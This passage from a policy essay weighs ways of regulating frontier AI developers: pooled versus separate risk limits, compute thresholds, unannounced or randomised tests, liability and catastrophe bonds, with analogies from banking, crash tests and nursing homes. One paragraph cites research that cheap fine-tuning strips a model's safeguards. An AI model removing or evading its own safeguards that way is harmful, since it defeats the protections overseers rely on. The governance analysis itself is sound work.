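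Christoph accepts that computing power isn't itself harm, and that developers might split up training runs to avoid the rules. He compares the permits to banks' risk weights and concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. That argument is reasonable where no limits exist, but weaker as a case for replacing separate limits that already work. Independent evaluation would at least avoid the conflict of interest that the German banks had in estimating their own risks.

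Other trading schemes have different aims or are much less developed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances for the computing that deployed models use to serve consumers, mainly to encourage efficiency. *Risk Contracts*, a self-described "crackpot idea" posted on a forum, would let people who bought enough of a global risk budget run an experiment that might destroy the world.

Investors could also price AI risk through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that an AI developer pay investors every year, and that the investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The developer's payment would depend on a single index of its safety, so strong testing could make up for weak security, as in an overall grade. The article suggests that each of five leading companies might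 pay about $10 million a year. If a better score cut that by a third, the company would save about $3 million a year, far less than the hundreds of millions that the article says leading labs spend on safety.

All pooled limits depend on accurate estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a threshold may reward companies for artificially low estimates. Pooling can make such errors worse. Suppose a company estimates one danger correctly but another at half its true size. Separate limits of 6 units each would allow 6 real units of the first and 12 of the second, 18 in total. Under a pooled limit of 12, the company could use the whole allowance on the second danger and reach 24 real units.

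### Separate floors and the case against having many

Crash tests provide the best evidence for setting a separate minimum standard for each hazard, since carmakers improved the passenger's side once it had its own rating. The main drawback is that a company may have to spend money on one hazard when the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

American nursing-home ratings use a milder version. Chen and Dillender explain that a home with one star for health inspections can't get more than two stars overall. Good staffing can still make up for an ordinary inspection result, but not for the worst one. An AI safety index could similarly cap a company's overall grade at a D if it gets an F in any domain.

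Setting many minimum requirements could spread staff too thinly. A company with 40 safety testers can assign 10 to each of 4 hazards but only 2 to each of 20. If a useful test needs 5 people, testing all 20 hazards would produce 20 poor tests. BP's refineries were similarly overloaded.

Floors can also reward paperwork, especially when nobody knows how to measure what they require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's regulatory proposals and found that most of the necessary measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors did not yet exist. Under such a floor, a company can do little except write a document saying that it complies.

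This is a good argument for setting few minimum requirements and making them precise. Chen and Dillender studied 14 kinds of citation for poor care and found that some led to lasting improvements, while those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had limited effects. Regulators could reserve full tests for severe hazards and use a quick check to decide which other hazards need them. They could also specify the result a company must achieve and let it choose the safeguards, which would avoid some of the rigidity Karnofsky saw at Anthropic.

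Merging the separate minimums into an average would reduce paperwork, but it would also let a company give up on the hardest hazard. The number of testers isn't fixed, because a rule can require a company to hire enough of them, as the European Code does, though finding them may take time.

### A second, cruder limit

A second limit can help when companies are good at exploiting the first, as the leverage ratio seems to have done with European banks. The drawback is that such a limit treats safe and dangerous activities alike.

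The obvious crude measure for AI is the computing power used in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate it before building a model and that data centres may be able to verify it. The report still advises against using it alone, because it doesn't reflect how people use a model or the growing share of computing that models use to reason after training. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends it only as a first filter.

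A computing threshold also lacks the leverage ratio's main strength, which is that capital absorbs losses whichever loan goes bad. The threshold only determines which models the rules cover. A closer equivalent would be a safeguard that limits harm from many dangers, such as releasing every powerful model to a small group first. Staged release would delay useful models along with dangerous ones, and would do little to limit harm a model causes inside the company.

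### Tests that widen or change without notice

The crash tests also show that widening a test works but that delay does harm, because carmakers had years to improve only the parts that were tested.

Companies can also adjust to the timing of a test. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study areas where American air monitors ran on a predictable schedule, once every six days. Air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some local governments helped coordinate the temporary cuts.

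It is hard to make inspections a surprise. Inspections of American nursing homes are officially unannounced, but Chen and Dillender found that on the day of the strongest response, nurses at the average home worked about 10 more hours in total and nurse assistants about 7 more. Almost all the extra staffing disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings were still useful for comparing homes, since patients in homes with above-median inspection ratings were 0.8 percentage points less likely to die within 90 days. A test that companies prepare for may therefore identify the safer company while making all of them look safer than they are.

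Regulators can also avoid revealing which hazard they will test. Suppose a company has 10 units of effort, and a regulator will test one of two hazards and fail the company if it has spent less than 5 units on that one. If the company knows which hazard the regulator will test, it can ignore the other. If the regulator chooses by coin toss, the company must spend 5 units on each to be sure of passing. According to *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), the philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the same argument about civil service examinations in 1830.

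Ederer and his co-authors modeled a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and an employer who doesn't. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. Leaving the weights uncertain makes a risk-averse worker balance the two, but the worker needs higher pay to accept the risk. Uncertain weights work best when the worker is very risk-averse or only slightly prefers one task. They do worse than published weights if the worker doesn't mind risk much or the employer has little need for balance.

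AI developers know more than regulators about their own weak points. A failed test could delay a valuable product, so developers may be cautious enough for secret tests to discourage them from neglecting some hazards. But a company needs time to improve its security, so it has to know well in advance which hazards it must guard against. A regulator could therefore publish the hazards and keep the specific tests secret.

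### Cancelling surplus credit

The EU reduced the waterbed effect by cancelling allowances, though the benefit depends on timing. Under Christoph's permit scheme, a regulator could cancel the 10 permits that the first company no longer needed. This would stop the rival from using them, but the first company would lose the money from selling them and have less reason to improve its safeguards. Cancelling half would split the benefit between the company and the public.

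A company that judges its overall risk could do something similar to cancelling permits by lowering its risk limit whenever a safeguard improved. If better monitoring cut its estimated risk from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, 0.1 percent would become the new limit, and the company could no longer use the improvement to justify weaker training. But it might delay reporting improvements to avoid a stricter limit. Nobody has tested this idea on AI companies.

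### Duties on both the developer and its customers

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, setting minimum safety requirements for both the developer and its customer prevents the developer from leaving safety work to the customer. This result is theoretical, but there is also a practical reason to regulate both. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) cites research in which further training cheaply removed a model's safeguards while preserving most of its abilities. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident, even when the training data are harmless. It typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so a computing threshold is unlikely to cover it.

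The drawback is the number of companies involved, since a few developers train the most capable models but many more companies adapt them. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that safety duties could burden small companies. A regulator could reduce that burden by requiring a company to retest only the safeguards its changes might affect.

### Reporting effort on every hazard

Lu's study of nursing homes shows the risk of publishing results for only some kinds of care, because the unpublished kinds declined. A report of total staff hours would have missed that decline. To avoid the same problem, AI companies would need to report both effort and results, separately for each hazard.

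Campos and colleagues propose a risk register that comes close to this. For each risk, it lists the person responsible, the level of danger before and after safeguards, and an action plan with deadlines and resources. If a company moved ten people from work on manipulation risks to work on cyberattack risks, the register could show both the move and any later change in risk. But the company would keep the register for its own staff, so a regulator would need access. Publishing all of it could help attackers find weak defences.

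A register can't list a danger that nobody has thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that early planning determines which kinds of harm a company emphasises and how it measures success. To find unforeseen dangers, Campos and colleagues would have internal and outside testers search without a fixed list of categories. This takes skilled people away from work on known hazards, and it is hard to tell whether testers who find nothing have searched well.

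### Liability for what no test covers

Liability can cover hazards that nobody listed in advance, because a court can consider the harm after it happens. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) argues that developers should be liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, even if they couldn't predict exactly how their system would behave. This would give developers a reason to guard against untested dangers.

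The threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. A company worth $200 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay for only a fifth of it. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the other leading AI companies jointly liable for the rest. This wouldn't change the limit on what the company itself could lose, but a version of the proposal in Lawfare argues that it would give rivals a reason to watch the company closely.

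Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against the worst disasters and charge each one a fee before anything goes wrong, based on experts' estimates of the risk it poses. The fee could reflect dangers that no official test measures, if the experts thought of them, but it would rely on the same uncertain estimates as a pooled limit.

Some proposals would weaken liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if a government-authorised private body certified them. This would encourage companies to accept outside standards, but a certified company would have less reason to prevent kinds of misuse that those standards missed. Limiting the protection to the kinds of misuse the certifier had tested for would preserve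 more of the incentive to prevent the others.
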